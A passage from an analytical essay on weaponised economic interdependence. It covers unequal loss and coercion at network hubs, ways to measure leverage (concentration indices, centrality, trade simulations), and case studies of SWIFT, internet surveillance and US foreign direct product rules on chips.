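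Even in a lopsided network, a government that controls a hub may lose heavily by closing it. Suppose that closing the hub would cost the target 100 and the government's own firms 90 in lost sales. The target has no alternative route, but it may doubt that the government would carry out the threat. If those firms would lose only 5, the threat is much easier to believe. Unequal loss is this difference between what the target loses and what the state imposing the cut-off loses.

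Hubs tend to produce unequal losses, which is a large part of why they are useful for coercion. In a star network of six firms, a hub that refuses to deal with one outer firm loses one of its five partners, while that firm loses contact with everybody. In a ring, two neighbours that break with each other each lose one of their two ties. In a complete network of six, each loses one tie out of five, and the two can still trade through any of the other four firms. As a hub gains customers, it loses a smaller share of its business by excluding one of them, and the excluded customer loses access to more partners.

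The target may also retaliate. If it can impose a loss of 80 on the first government by closing something else, then carrying out a threat that would have cost 5 now costs 85. A sensible government would go ahead only if its aim were worth more than that. The retaliation can come through an entirely different network, so we cannot tell whether losses are unequal by studying one network alone. Customers can also join forces. In a three-person experiment by Cook and Gillmore in 1984, the two weaker people could form a coalition against the stronger one, and when they did, the two sides earned almost equal profits. Coalitions were more likely when the imbalance was more severe. A government gives customers less reason to join forces if it excludes only one at a time.

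Coercion is still possible when both sides would lose equally. A government that accepts heavy damage to its own firms may convince the target that it is serious, whereas one that risks little might be bluffing. But a government will probably accept such damage only for aims it values highly, which is a narrower use of economic power than Farrell and Newman describe.

### Denial and coercion

A government may close a node for denial or for coercion. Denial means keeping something from the target, and it works if the target cannot get that thing elsewhere. Coercion means threatening a loss to change what the target does, so it depends on the target's decision.

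Suppose that closing a critical node would cause the target a loss of 100 units. If giving in to a demand would cause a loss of 40, the target's government should give in, provided it believes the threat. If giving in would cause a loss of 150, perhaps because ministers would lose office, it should refuse and accept the cut-off. The coercing state would then have completely succeeded in denying access but failed to coerce. If the target could use a detour at a loss of only 30, it should also refuse the demand that would cause a loss of 40, and the coercing state could obtain only concessions that the target values at less than 30. In an evenly connected network, detours cause almost no loss, so hardly any demands would succeed.

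Coercion also requires the target to believe that it will keep or regain access if it complies. A government that intends to deprive a rival of a technology permanently cannot promise this, so the more committed it is to denial, the less it can gain by coercion. Past cases are also hard to assess, because when a threat works, the target gives way before anyone cuts off access, and there may be no public event to count.

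### Wagner's objection

Even if the preceding claims about loss are right, dependence may not bring political influence. Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, made this objection to Hirschman and to Keohane and Nye three decades before Farrell and Newman's article.

Suppose that countries A and B together gain 100 from their trade and that B needs the trade more. A can use this advantage to get better terms, say 70 for itself and 30 for B. A also wants B's vote at the United Nations, but giving it would leave B's government worse off by 20. If A has already bargained as hard as it can, it has to return at least 20 of its gains to get the vote, and it will do so only if the vote is worth more than 20 to A.

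That condition compares the value of the vote to A with the loss it causes B, regardless of how much each country depends on the other. The same test would apply if the original split had been 50–50, or if A had been the more dependent of the two. Wagner therefore concludes that unequal dependence does not imply political influence. The argument assumes only that the two sides leave no mutual gain unused when they bargain. It also implies that a large state that sets its tariffs to get the best possible terms of trade has nothing left with which to buy political influence. On this view, Nazi Germany could gain influence by paying more than world prices for eastern European exports, which amounted to a subsidy. Hirschman agreed that such subsidies could work, but he denied that they were necessary.

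The best reply is that the bargaining power at a hub is often still unused. In Wagner's example, A has already used its advantage to get 70. But private firms usually set the terms for using a hub, without asking what their government might want later. SWIFT's users own it, so they keep most of the benefit. If a bank pays 2 for a service worth 100 to it, the bank has 98 to lose, and nobody has yet asked for anything in return for that 98.

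In the Choi, Galeotti and Goyal experiments, the critical intermediaries and the others on their route left the buyer and seller with at most 20 per cent of the gain. This made the critical intermediaries poor instruments of coercion in one respect, because people who gain so little from access have little to fear from losing it. Other things being equal, a government gets more leverage from a hub that charges low prices than from one that already takes everything its customers can pay.

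Wagner could answer that a government able to demand a vote could demand money instead, so it must value the vote more than the money it gives up. This is logically right, but the condition is often easy to meet. A levy on every foreign bank that used SWIFT would need the consent of allies and would give thousands of customers a reason to look for an alternative, while a political demand can fall on one target. A government may also well value stopping a nuclear programme more than any fee it could realistically collect.

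Wagner's qualifications also support the reply. He warns that governments may value trade quite differently from markets. In a sudden oil shortage, for example, a foreign supplier's bargaining power may be greater than its market power. His model has two countries with complete information about each other, which would settle without carrying out a threat, so it does not explain why cut-offs happen. He also expected unequal dependence to matter even less in a world of many countries, since they can form other economic and political coalitions. That seems reasonable for a country that can take its trade elsewhere, but it is much less convincing at a critical node, because the country must go through the same hub to reach any other partner.

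## How can the asymmetry be measured?

In real networks, we usually don't know what each alternative costs, although the worked examples of detours assumed that we did. Customs records show what countries bought from each other last year, but not who else could have supplied those goods. Researchers can either measure the recorded network or model what would happen if part of it closed.

### Market share and centrality

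The simplest measure is market share, which is one country's exports of a product divided by the world's. To describe a whole market in one number, economists square each supplier's percentage share and add up the squares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, and it reaches 10,000 when there is only one supplier. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) points out that the index began as a measure of the power of nations, although economists now use it mostly for firms. The US Department of Justice regards a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. Five suppliers with equal shares exceed that threshold with a score of 2,000, yet a customer cut off by one can still turn to the other four.

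Export shares can also misrepresent who makes a product. In the UN trade data for 2023 reproduced in the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), Hong Kong was the largest exporter of chips, with 20 per cent of world exports, ahead of Taiwan with 18 per cent and China with 14 per cent. But Hong Kong mostly re-exports chips made elsewhere. The totals also combine the cheapest chips with the most advanced.

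Centrality measures take in more of the network. Let *w*ᵢⱼ be the value of trade between nodes *i* and *j*. Strength centrality is the total value of a node's ties:

*S*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ

We have already used betweenness to compare the star and the ring. If *g*ⱼₖ is the number of shortest routes between *j* and *k*, and *g*ⱼₖ(*i*) is the number of those that run through *i*, then

*B*ᵢ = sum over all pairs *j*, *k* of *g*ⱼₖ(*i*) / *g*ⱼₖ

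Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if it trades heavily with other nodes that have high scores:

*E*ᵢ = (1/λ) × Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ⱼ

Each node's score depends on its partners' scores, so a computer solves the equations for all nodes together. The constant λ is the largest value for which the equations have a nonzero solution.

These measures can disagree completely. The table applies them to the two groups of ten firms that a single shipping company connects, with every tie worth 1.

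| Node | Strength | Eigenvector (ordinary firm = 1) | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | 9 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Firm that deals with the shipping company | 10 | 1.02 | 99 |
| Shipping company | 2 | 0.23 | 100 |

Strength and eigenvector centrality rank the shipping company last, although closing it would separate the two groups. Betweenness ranks it first, but it counts only the shortest routes, so a node can score highly even if there is a slightly longer route around it. Betweenness also suits messages better than manufactured goods. A machine that the Netherlands sells to Taiwan stays in Taiwan, which then sends chips to the United States, so no single product travels the whole route from the Netherlands to the United States.

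Share, strength, betweenness and eigenvector centrality all describe trade that has already happened. None of them can show that a rival's version of a product is not good enough unless the data separate product grades. They also leave out suppliers that could enter the market but have not needed to, and how long entry would take.

### Simulating 3,160 broken relationships

In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Ashwin Bhattathiripad and Vipin Veetil accounted for substitutes by modelling how trade would adjust. They used a table of who bought what from whom in 2022, covering 80 economies and 50 industries. They simulated a break in trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of economies and compared what each side lost as a share of its own economic activity.

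In each simulation, trade between the two countries falls by 90 per cent in both directions. Buyers look for the same product from their other suppliers, in proportion to what they already bought from each, and sellers approach their other customers in the same way. Thirty per cent of the displaced trade is not replaced. Suppose a German steelmaker buys 100 units of coal a year, 40 of them from Russia. A break with Russia displaces 36 units, of which the steelmaker replaces about 25, leaving it about 11 short. If it used to buy twice as much from Australia as from Indonesia, it asks Australia for twice as much extra coal as Indonesia.

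In the model, prices stay fixed and no supplier can sell more than before. Australia therefore has to divert the extra coal from another customer, who may buy the coal that Russia can no longer sell to Germany. The steelmaker can only partly replace missing coal with other inputs, so its output falls. Its customers then run short and its other suppliers lose orders. The model follows these effects through the world economy until they settle.

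In the median pair, one side lost a share of its activity 4.4 times as large as the other's. Only about one pair in seven was close to balance, with a ratio of three to two or less. A break between Canada and the United States would cost Canada 9.3 per cent of its activity and the United States 1.0 per cent. A break between Vietnam and China would cost Vietnam 11.5 per cent and China 0.4 per cent. The assumption that 30 per cent of displaced trade is lost strongly affects the size of these losses but barely affects which side loses more.

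A simple formula separates the effect of economic size from the rest of the imbalance. For countries A and B,

A's percentage loss / B's percentage loss = (B's size / A's size) × (A's dollar loss / B's dollar loss)

In the median pair, one economy is about five times the size of the other, but the larger dollar loss is only about 1.3 times the smaller. The larger economy is the stronger side in 94 per cent of pairs. Where it is no more than twice the size of the other, however, the smaller economy is the stronger side in 23 per cent of pairs. South Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but Korea is the weaker side because it buys mostly fuel and ores from Australia, and its factories cannot run without them. Losing a dollar of these imports reduces Korea's economic activity by about $4.60, while losing the same dollar of sales reduces Australia's by about $1.70. Trade surpluses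 barely predict which side is stronger, as the country with the surplus is the stronger side in only 54 per cent of pairs.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil then ran the model on trade data from the time of past sanctions. The country that started the sanctions was the stronger side in 32 of 36 cases. The retaliating side was stronger in only three of nine retaliations. In a separate database of sanctions, the side imposing them was stronger in 170 of 185 episodes.

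This is evidence about who starts sanctions, not whether they work. A much simpler rule, that the larger economy usually starts them, would probably predict this nearly as well. In one of the four exceptions, China restricted exports of rare earths to Japan in 2010, although the model rates the two countries as almost balanced, with Japan slightly ahead. Rare earths were a very small part of their trade, so they barely affect the result of a simulation that stops all trade at once.

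### How leverage rises with control

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, ask how much a state can demand of foreign firms before they would rather lose access to what the state controls. Maggiori (2026), in *Geoeconomics*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with ASML. In his example, the US government threatens to apply its foreign direct product rule unless ASML stops selling to Chinese customers. The rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. ASML should comply if it would lose less by giving up the Chinese sales than by facing the rule.

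The slides also give a simplified formula for the percentage loss that a state can threaten by withholding what it controls in one sector:

loss ∝ *Ω* × 1/(*σ* − 1) × ln(1/(1 − *ω*))

*Ω* is the share of the target's spending that goes to the sector, and *ω* is the share of that sector's spending that the coercing state controls. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers. If *σ* is 6, a supplier whose price rises by 1 per cent relative to its competitors' prices sells about 6 per cent less relative to them. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are much harder to replace.

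Suppose a country spends 5 per cent of its budget on financial services, and a foreign government controls 95 per cent of them. The formula gives 0.05 × 1.28 × 3.00, or about 0.19. If the country spends 50 per cent of its budget on goods and the same government controls 30 per cent of those, the result is 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.36, or about 0.04. The government has about five times as much leverage through finance, although the country spends ten times as much on goods.

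If the government's control of financial services falls from 95 to 85 per cent, its leverage falls from 0.19 to 0.12. In their essay, Clayton and colleagues write that at 85 per cent leverage "dissipates rapidly", which seems a little strong for a fall of just over a third. Their broader point holds, however, because a rival that grows from 1 to 10 per cent of the market halves the leverage, while growing from 10 to 20 per cent removes only another 15 per cent of the original amount.

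Clayton and colleagues apply this approach to trade data and find that most threats are weak, because the threatening state controls too little of the sector or the target can easily find substitutes. Finance is an important exception, because the United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90 per cent of the financial services a country imports. China's leverage comes almost entirely from manufacturing.

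The estimates depend heavily on *σ*, which is hard to measure, and they assume that firms have had time to reorganise their purchases. Clayton and colleagues also acknowledge that using broad sectors may mask China's much higher share of narrower ones, such as rare earths.

### Losses at home and losses over time

The formula leaves out what a cut-off would cost the state that imposes it. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, include this by defining one country's power over another as a ratio:

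power = damage to the target / damage to the country's own industries

A country has a lot of power in this sense if it can disrupt an industry that adds little value at home but that many valuable products abroad depend on, without much further damage to its own economy. China's production of rare-earth metals and magnets is an example. The ratio can be high in both directions, because two countries can have considerable power over each other through different supply chains.

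Elliott and Jackson also show that a disruption can do far more damage in the short run than in the long run. The world spends about $500 billion a year on integrated circuits, which go into final products worth about $5 trillion. If circuit production becomes 5 per cent less productive, the long-run cost is about 5 per cent of $500 billion, or $25 billion, because buyers adjust and pay a little more. But if 5 per cent of circuits suddenly go missing, manufacturers may be unable to make 5 per cent of the products that need them, a loss of $250 billion. In terms of the detour rule, the loss starts near the value of the whole trade and falls towards the extra cost of the alternative as buyers adjust.

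The $250 billion is an upper limit. The loss is smaller if manufacturers have several suppliers, and it shrinks as rising prices direct the scarce chips to their most valuable uses. Elliott and Jackson cite evidence that firms can hardly substitute one input for another within a quarter but can do so to some extent within a year. A measure based on annual spending can therefore badly underestimate the damage from a short cut-off. They quote the economist Lawrence Summers, who imagined colleagues arguing that losing 80 per cent of the electricity supply could reduce output by no more than 3 per cent, because electricity is only 4 per cent of the economy.

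### Which exporters would be hardest to replace?

The National Security Data and Policy Institute at the University of Virginia has applied network measures to trade in the materials used to make electronics. The April instalment of its *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) matches 18 materials to customs codes and identifies 13 commodities for which a single country accounted for more than half of world exports in at least one of the previous ten years.

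In May, NSDPI reported simulations in which removing the top tenth of trading countries broke up the networks for many key materials. No government could remove so many countries at once, so this is better evidence of fragility than of anyone's leverage. NSDPI's June study ranked countries by the shock that losing each one would cause. The United States was especially exposed to suppliers of processed inputs, above all China, Britain, Germany and the rest of the European Union. China depended less on its suppliers overall but relied heavily on Myanmar, Thailand and Brazil, which was also important to the United States.

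In July, NSDPI looked for exporters that would be hard to replace. Its algorithm picked out countries that had an outsized effect on the flow of trade and an unusual pattern of exports, which few others might be able to match. The leading countries were the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan. Some of these results are easy to explain, since Congo is the leading producer of cobalt and tantalum, and Turkey has the largest known deposits of boron.

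But NSDPI acknowledged that its initial results gave China too little weight. This is a serious flaw, because its own April data showed that China accounted for about three-quarters of rare-earth exports by value in most years. An unusual export pattern is also only indirect evidence, because other countries may be able to make the same product but have had no reason to. NSDPI warns that measures based on existing trade can make habit look like a real constraint.

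### What country trade data cannot show

Country-level trade data cannot show that only one firm can supply a machine. Chip production involves hundreds of suppliers in dozens of countries, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), but only one of them, the Dutch firm ASML, sells EUV lithography machines. In international customs data, these machines share a code with older lithography machines and with the etching and deposition tools that several countries export. The Netherlands could therefore have a quarter of world exports under that code and still be the only source of EUV machines.

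NSDPI used six-digit codes, the most detailed available to it. The same problem arises with photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography. Their code also covers other photographic chemicals, so figures for that code understate Japan's dominance in photoresists.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil's simulated cut-offs also treat products from the same industry as interchangeable. In their model, a break between China and Taiwan reduces Taiwan's activity by 7.4 per cent and China's by only 0.6 per cent. Taiwan makes close to 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to figures that Elliott and Jackson cite, but in the model a buyer can replace them with any other electronics.

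Simulations that cut off existing trade also miss the harm from export bans already in force. Dutch controls have kept EUV machines out of China, so there are no sales for a simulation to stop. It would show no loss to China, even though the restriction is already doing damage.

### Three tests for a hub

Because of these gaps, we have to examine each suspected hub individually. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, gives three criteria for a chokepoint. A country or a group of close allies must have a near-monopoly, substitutes must be unavailable in the short term, and using the position must hurt the target much more than the user. Slightly adapted, these criteria are the first three of our tests: no route around the node, slow replacement and unequal loss. The fourth concerns the state's legal reach and institutions.

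Fishman argues for requiring a near-monopoly by comparing two market shares. The United States is the world's largest importer, but it buys only about 13 per cent of world imports, so a country shut out of the American market could still sell to nearly 90 per cent of the world economy. China, by contrast, refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, so a customer it cuts off can turn only to the remaining tenth. Fishman thinks the small American share helps explain why American tariffs have often failed as coercion. In 2025 Brazil and China sold much less to the United States but set records for total exports.

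A large market share is good evidence that a node cannot be bypassed, but it does not prove it. A supplier with 60 per cent of a market may be unavoidable if its rivals are sold out or make a lower grade. If a supplier has 90 per cent, the remaining 10 per cent may still be enough for a single excluded customer. The test is therefore whether the particular target can get enough of a good enough product from someone the coercing state does not control.

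Medical masks show why the speed of replacement matters. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China and made less than a tenth of what it needed. When China restricted exports, American shops ran out. But masks are simple to make, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to start production. The US Treasury secretary is more optimistic, forecasting that the country could break China's hold on rare earths in two years, but even that would leave a long period of exposure. Whether replacement is too slow also depends on the target's stockpiles, because a country with three years' supply could wait out a two-year gap.

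Canada's position shows why the first two tests are not enough. It sends more than 75 per cent of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly redirect them, partly because its pipelines run south. Yet American refineries, power grids and car plants need Canadian supplies. Fishman cites an estimate that a 25 per cent tariff on Canada would cost each American household about $700. The Trump administration exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the average tariff actually charged was 3.1 per cent.

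Rare earths easily pass the test of unequal loss. In 2024, China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting them and the magnets made from them. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 per cent of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would reduce US output by more than $600 billion. That seems high for a partial shortage of one metal, but even a tenth of that loss would be more than 17 times China's export revenue from rare earths and magnets.

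## Why can only some states use a hub?

A hub can have no substitute and still be of little use to its host government. In Farrell and Newman's account, a government first needs jurisdiction, which can be physical, such as over a cable station or data centre on its soil, or legal, such as over the firm that runs the hub. The government also needs institutions that can use that jurisdiction to issue orders, such as an agency with the power to demand records or punish a firm that keeps serving a banned customer. The country's laws and norms must allow such orders.

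Few governments have jurisdiction over a major hub, because most hubs are in rich countries, above all the United States. Farrell and Newman say this is partly because the latest wave of globalisation began when American and other western firms led in innovation. A review in Inside Story of their later book, *Underground Empire*, adds that the networks these companies built followed older lines of American power.

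### Watching and excluding through SWIFT

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should go to the banks. It resisted government pressure for much of the 1990s.

After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury concluded that it could lawfully subpoena SWIFT's data. SWIFT had its headquarters in Belgium but kept a mirror copy of its records in Virginia, which made the subpoenas especially hard to resist. SWIFT secretly supplied data to the Treasury's Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, which used the records to find financial links between suspects. Some European politicians later objected on civil-liberties grounds, and the Obama administration sent its secretaries of state and the Treasury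 to defend the programme. According to Farrell and Newman, the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved, as long as the United States shared what it learned.

SWIFT was already a hub in the 1990s, so its position in the network cannot explain why it refused the Financial Action Task Force then but obeyed the US Treasury after the September 11 attacks. The Treasury could enforce its subpoenas, and the attacks had changed what governments were willing to demand.

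Excluding a country required a more public decision. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT. In January 2012 the American pressure group United Against Nuclear Iran wrote to SWIFT, accusing Iran of using the system to finance its nuclear weapons programme. On 2 February the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the US government impose sanctions on SWIFT. In March the European Union banned messaging services from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Its chief executive, Lazaro Campos, called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".

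The ban became a bargaining point in the nuclear negotiations. Iran clearly wanted access back, and its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, made removing the ban a top priority. The 2015 agreement included the ban's removal, but we cannot tell how much the ban alone contributed to the agreement because it reinforced other sanctions.

### When two governments share a hub

Farrell and Newman doubt that either the United States or the European Union could easily have acted alone to remove Iran's banks from SWIFT in 2012. The European Union would probably not have acted without American pressure, and the United States might have struggled against united European opposition, because SWIFT is mainly in Europe. They conclude that governments may need to cooperate when control of the important hubs is split between them.

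Events in 2018 complicate this. The United States left the nuclear agreement and threatened to restore the SWIFT restrictions. Although the European Union resisted, SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions, saying publicly that it was acting to keep the financial system stable.

Whether governments need to cooperate seems to depend on how they share control. Rival governments that each control a competing hub need each other's help to exclude a bank, as with the two clearing houses. But if two governments have power over the same hub, one of them may be able to exclude a bank alone. It only has to make the hub's owners fear disobeying it more than offending the other government. In 2018 the American threat outweighed European opposition.

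The European Union is weak here mainly because of its institutions and laws, not the size of its economy. Its instruments of financial regulation are fragmented, and Farrell and Newman find that it has controlled SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on formal sanctions, with prodding from the United States. It has no equivalent of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers American sanctions, and it lacks the legal instruments the United States adopted after 2001. It therefore cannot put the same pressure on banks outside Europe.

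In data privacy, by contrast, the European Union has both influence over important hubs and well-developed institutions, and Farrell and Newman cite research showing that it uses them effectively. The union has the same large market in both fields, yet it is strong in this one and weak in the other.

European privacy law also limits how much data internet providers may collect and store, which makes it harder for European governments to use those firms for surveillance. Governments can change such laws after a shock, but their own citizens and companies may resist, fearing the state will use its new powers on them too.

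### Watching without excluding on the internet

The United States had even greater dominance over the internet's hubs, but used them almost entirely for surveillance. Farrell and Newman cite an estimate that 70 per cent of the world's web traffic passed through northern Virginia. "This is a home game for us," said Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The PRISM programme let the government compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. The NSA also got AT&T and other telecommunications companies to help it copy traffic from the internet's main lines.

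American law shaped this surveillance but did not prevent it. When government lawyers found that an early programme, Stellar Wind, was illegal, the government replaced it with others. European governments spied too, but less of the world's traffic passed through their territory, and they relied heavily on what the United States chose to share.

To exclude a foreign country from these services, the US government would have had to order companies to turn customers away, and it had few legal tools for that. In the 1990s the Clinton administration had decided to let online businesses largely regulate themselves. American sanctions did apply to technology companies, but the government wrote exceptions meant to keep communication open in Iran and elsewhere. By contrast, the government could control foreign banks through American ones, because foreign banks use accounts at American banks to make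 dollar payments.

The US government also had reasons not to want to cut others off from the internet. The Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations believed that an open internet spread democracy and helped American companies. They were urging other governments not to control the internet, and openly using it as a weapon would have made that difficult.

Farrell and Newman give both explanations, and this case is not enough to tell them apart. A government that badly wanted to exclude others might have obtained the laws it needed. The comparison with SWIFT therefore shows that a state can dominate a hub without excluding others from it, but it is weaker evidence that missing institutions were the reason.

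### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

SWIFT had a data centre in Virginia, but a chip made in Taiwan may never enter the United States or contain any American parts. The foreign direct product rule can still give the US government authority over the chip. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), administers the rule.

BIS's *Foreign "Direct Product" Rules* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate result of using a technology or software. If an engineer builds a machine from an American design, the machine is a direct product of that design. A chip made on the machine is one step further from the design, so most versions of the rule also cover what a factory makes with such a machine.

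Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI processor and asks a foundry in Taiwan to manufacture it. The foundry has to answer five questions to find out whether it needs American permission.

1. Does it use a machine that is the direct product of listed American technology or software? The machine counts even if the toolmaker built it outside the United States.
2. Is the machine essential to making the chip? BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* includes testing equipment, so one essential American tester in a factory full of Japanese and Dutch machines would be enough.
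3. Does the rule cover this kind of product? An advanced AI processor qualifies, but a simple chip for a washing machine may not.
4. Does the rule cover the destination or the customer?
5. Does this particular sale need a licence? The regulations can cover a product without requiring a licence for every sale.

In this example the answer is yes each time, so the foundry needs a licence, which BIS can refuse, even though the designer, manufacturer and buyer are all outside the United States.

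BIS's 2024 summary lists twelve versions of the rule. They differ mainly in the products and customers they cover, as the five in the table show. The entry for advanced computing includes a later extension.

| Version | Foreign-made products | Destination or customer |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Products under national-security controls | Listed countries |
| Entity List, footnote 1 | Any product | Designated companies, originally Huawei |
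| Supercomputer | Any product | Supercomputers in China or Macau |
| Chipmaking equipment | Certain advanced tools | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China |
| Advanced computing | AI chips and computers containing them | Worldwide |

In December 2024 the advanced computing version covered only certain countries and customers. BIS later made its scope worldwide, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 keeps that scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and to several groups of countries, one of which includes China. In those five named countries, it exempts qualifying customers headquartered in the United States.

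Foundries must also presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI processors for data centres unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to do so when BIS has not approved or authorised the chip's designer.

The same rule also controls computing power that customers rent over the internet. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100 processors. Data centres that already provide this much to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) says this is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

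This is close to the power the United States lacked over internet services. BIS can use its existing export licence system to make the supply of chips depend on whom the data centre serves, so it does not have to order every foreign cloud company to turn Chinese customers away.

### American parts and American tools

A separate rule covers foreign products that contain American parts. BIS generally exempts a product if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries, such as Iran. If a foreign company sells a $10 million machine containing $2 million of controlled American parts, the American share is 20 per cent, which is below the usual threshold but above the one for Iran.

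For some chipmaking machines going to China, there is no minimum threshold for American content unless an exemption applies, so a single American chip of a specified type in the machine's electronics brings it under American control. For one class of lithography equipment, BIS allows the ordinary threshold if the exporting country has its own controls on the equipment, as Japan has had since 2023 and the Netherlands since 2024. An ally can therefore keep more authority over its own exports by adopting controls similar to the American ones.

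The content threshold would not help the foundry in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule depends on the tools used to make the chip, so the chip can contain no American parts and still need a licence.

### Why foreign firms obey

Any government could write a law claiming authority over factories abroad, but if its country's firms made nothing essential, foreign manufacturers could ignore the law or stop buying from that country. The American rule works because chipmakers would find it very hard to do without American technology.

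As in Maggiori's example of ASML, a foundry can be expected to give up the customers that the United States wants to exclude if losing American machines, spare parts and software would cost it more than losing those customers, even if its own government does not ask it to comply. Legal reach is therefore not fully independent of the other three tests. If the foundry could easily replace its American tools, the same rule would have much less force.

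Suppliers also help to enforce the rule. BIS provides a model certificate that a supplier can use to tell its customer that a product would fall under the rule if it went to certain buyers. The certificate is voluntary, but it helps firms several steps away from the American technology learn that the rule applies. BIS can also tell individual firms that a product needs a licence, and issue orders that bind both foreign and American firms.

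In *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Beaumier and Cartwright (2024) describe how a state can use a central position in one network to control another. They divide the chip industry into networks for design, materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips. They find the United States central only in design. It accounted for only 13 per cent of trade in assembled chips in 2019, but its position in design was enough to restrict other countries' access to those chips.

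They cite a similar argument by Emily Meierding about oil, which Farrell and Newman gave as an example of a market without a single point of control. The United States does not dominate oil sales, but it has much more power over the payment systems and cargo insurance that buyers and sellers need. A state may therefore be able to coerce others in a market without a hub if that market depends on another network that has one. The target can sometimes respond by changing only the second network. Russia and Venezuela, for example, have tried with varying success to sell oil without using dollars.

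### The firms in between

In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponised interdependence as something "an actor" can do, which could include a firm using its hub for its own purposes. Farrell and Newman's theory is about states, but states usually have to act through firms, which have their own interests. A messaging service wants customers to trust it, and a chip company wants to keep its sales.

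Gjesvik (2022), in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, argues that the theory too readily assumes that states can get these firms to cooperate. The study covers transatlantic internet cables and draws on industry conferences, licensing records and 28 interviews with industry insiders, independent experts and officials.

Telecommunications companies built most of the cables around the year 2000. One cable, TAT-14, belonged to a group of 48 companies, many of them partly or wholly state-owned. Such companies had long-standing ties to their governments. They also needed a landing licence to bring their cables ashore near large cities, where the customers were. Some licences obliged them to cooperate with intelligence agencies. One interviewee recalled that for two or three months after a cable was finished, "you had to look away while the equipment was installed".

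Since about 2010, Google, Facebook and other large internet companies have increasingly paid for new cables, mainly to connect their own data centres. They have more choice over locations than telephone companies, which have to serve customers where they live, and can therefore more easily avoid a government that demands too much. They are also richer and have weaker ties to intelligence agencies. Many now encrypt their traffic and publish reports on government requests for data.

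The routes across the Atlantic became less concentrated on the United States and Britain during this period, while American companies came to drive almost all the investment. Gjesvik argues that the US government's hold over these companies had weakened, although a map of ownership might suggest that it had gained power. In this account, a government's influence over a firm depends on their relative bargaining power, how far their interests and values agree, how the network is built, and whether people accept the government's authority as legitimate.

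Farrell and Newman acknowledged in 2021 that their framework had not really accounted for what firms do. The criticism is fair, though in their original article they described SWIFT's refusal in the 1990s and noted that firms may leave a network if the burden of state control outweighs the network's benefits.

Gjesvik's evidence is also more relevant to surveillance than to exclusion. A company can encrypt messages so that it has nothing readable to hand over, but encryption does not help it disobey an order to stop serving a customer. An American company can move a cable much more easily than it can escape American law. Some of the industry insiders may also have overstated their independence, since customers are more likely to trust a company that keeps its distance from intelligence agencies. Gjesvik accepts that governments can still regulate these companies and use their networks, though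 with more transparency and stricter court oversight.

Firms can resist exclusion through politics instead. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That May, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. The timing does not show whether firms, allies or the administration's own views mattered most. The November rule is still open to public comment, so companies have another chance to change it.

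### Can a state lose the privilege while the hub stays?

The United States gave up one such privilege in 2016. ICANN, a non-profit corporation under Californian law, helps run the internet's domain name system, and a contract with the Commerce Department gave the US government an implicit veto over it. Other governments had long objected, and their objections became harder to resist after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. The Obama administration let the contract expire in its last months, which ended the veto, but ICANN kept its role and remained a Californian corporation. The practical loss was probably small, because the veto was mainly a safeguard against other governments taking ICANN over.

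Encryption can have a similar effect on surveillance. An intelligence agency may keep its access to a cable but be unable to read most of the traffic.

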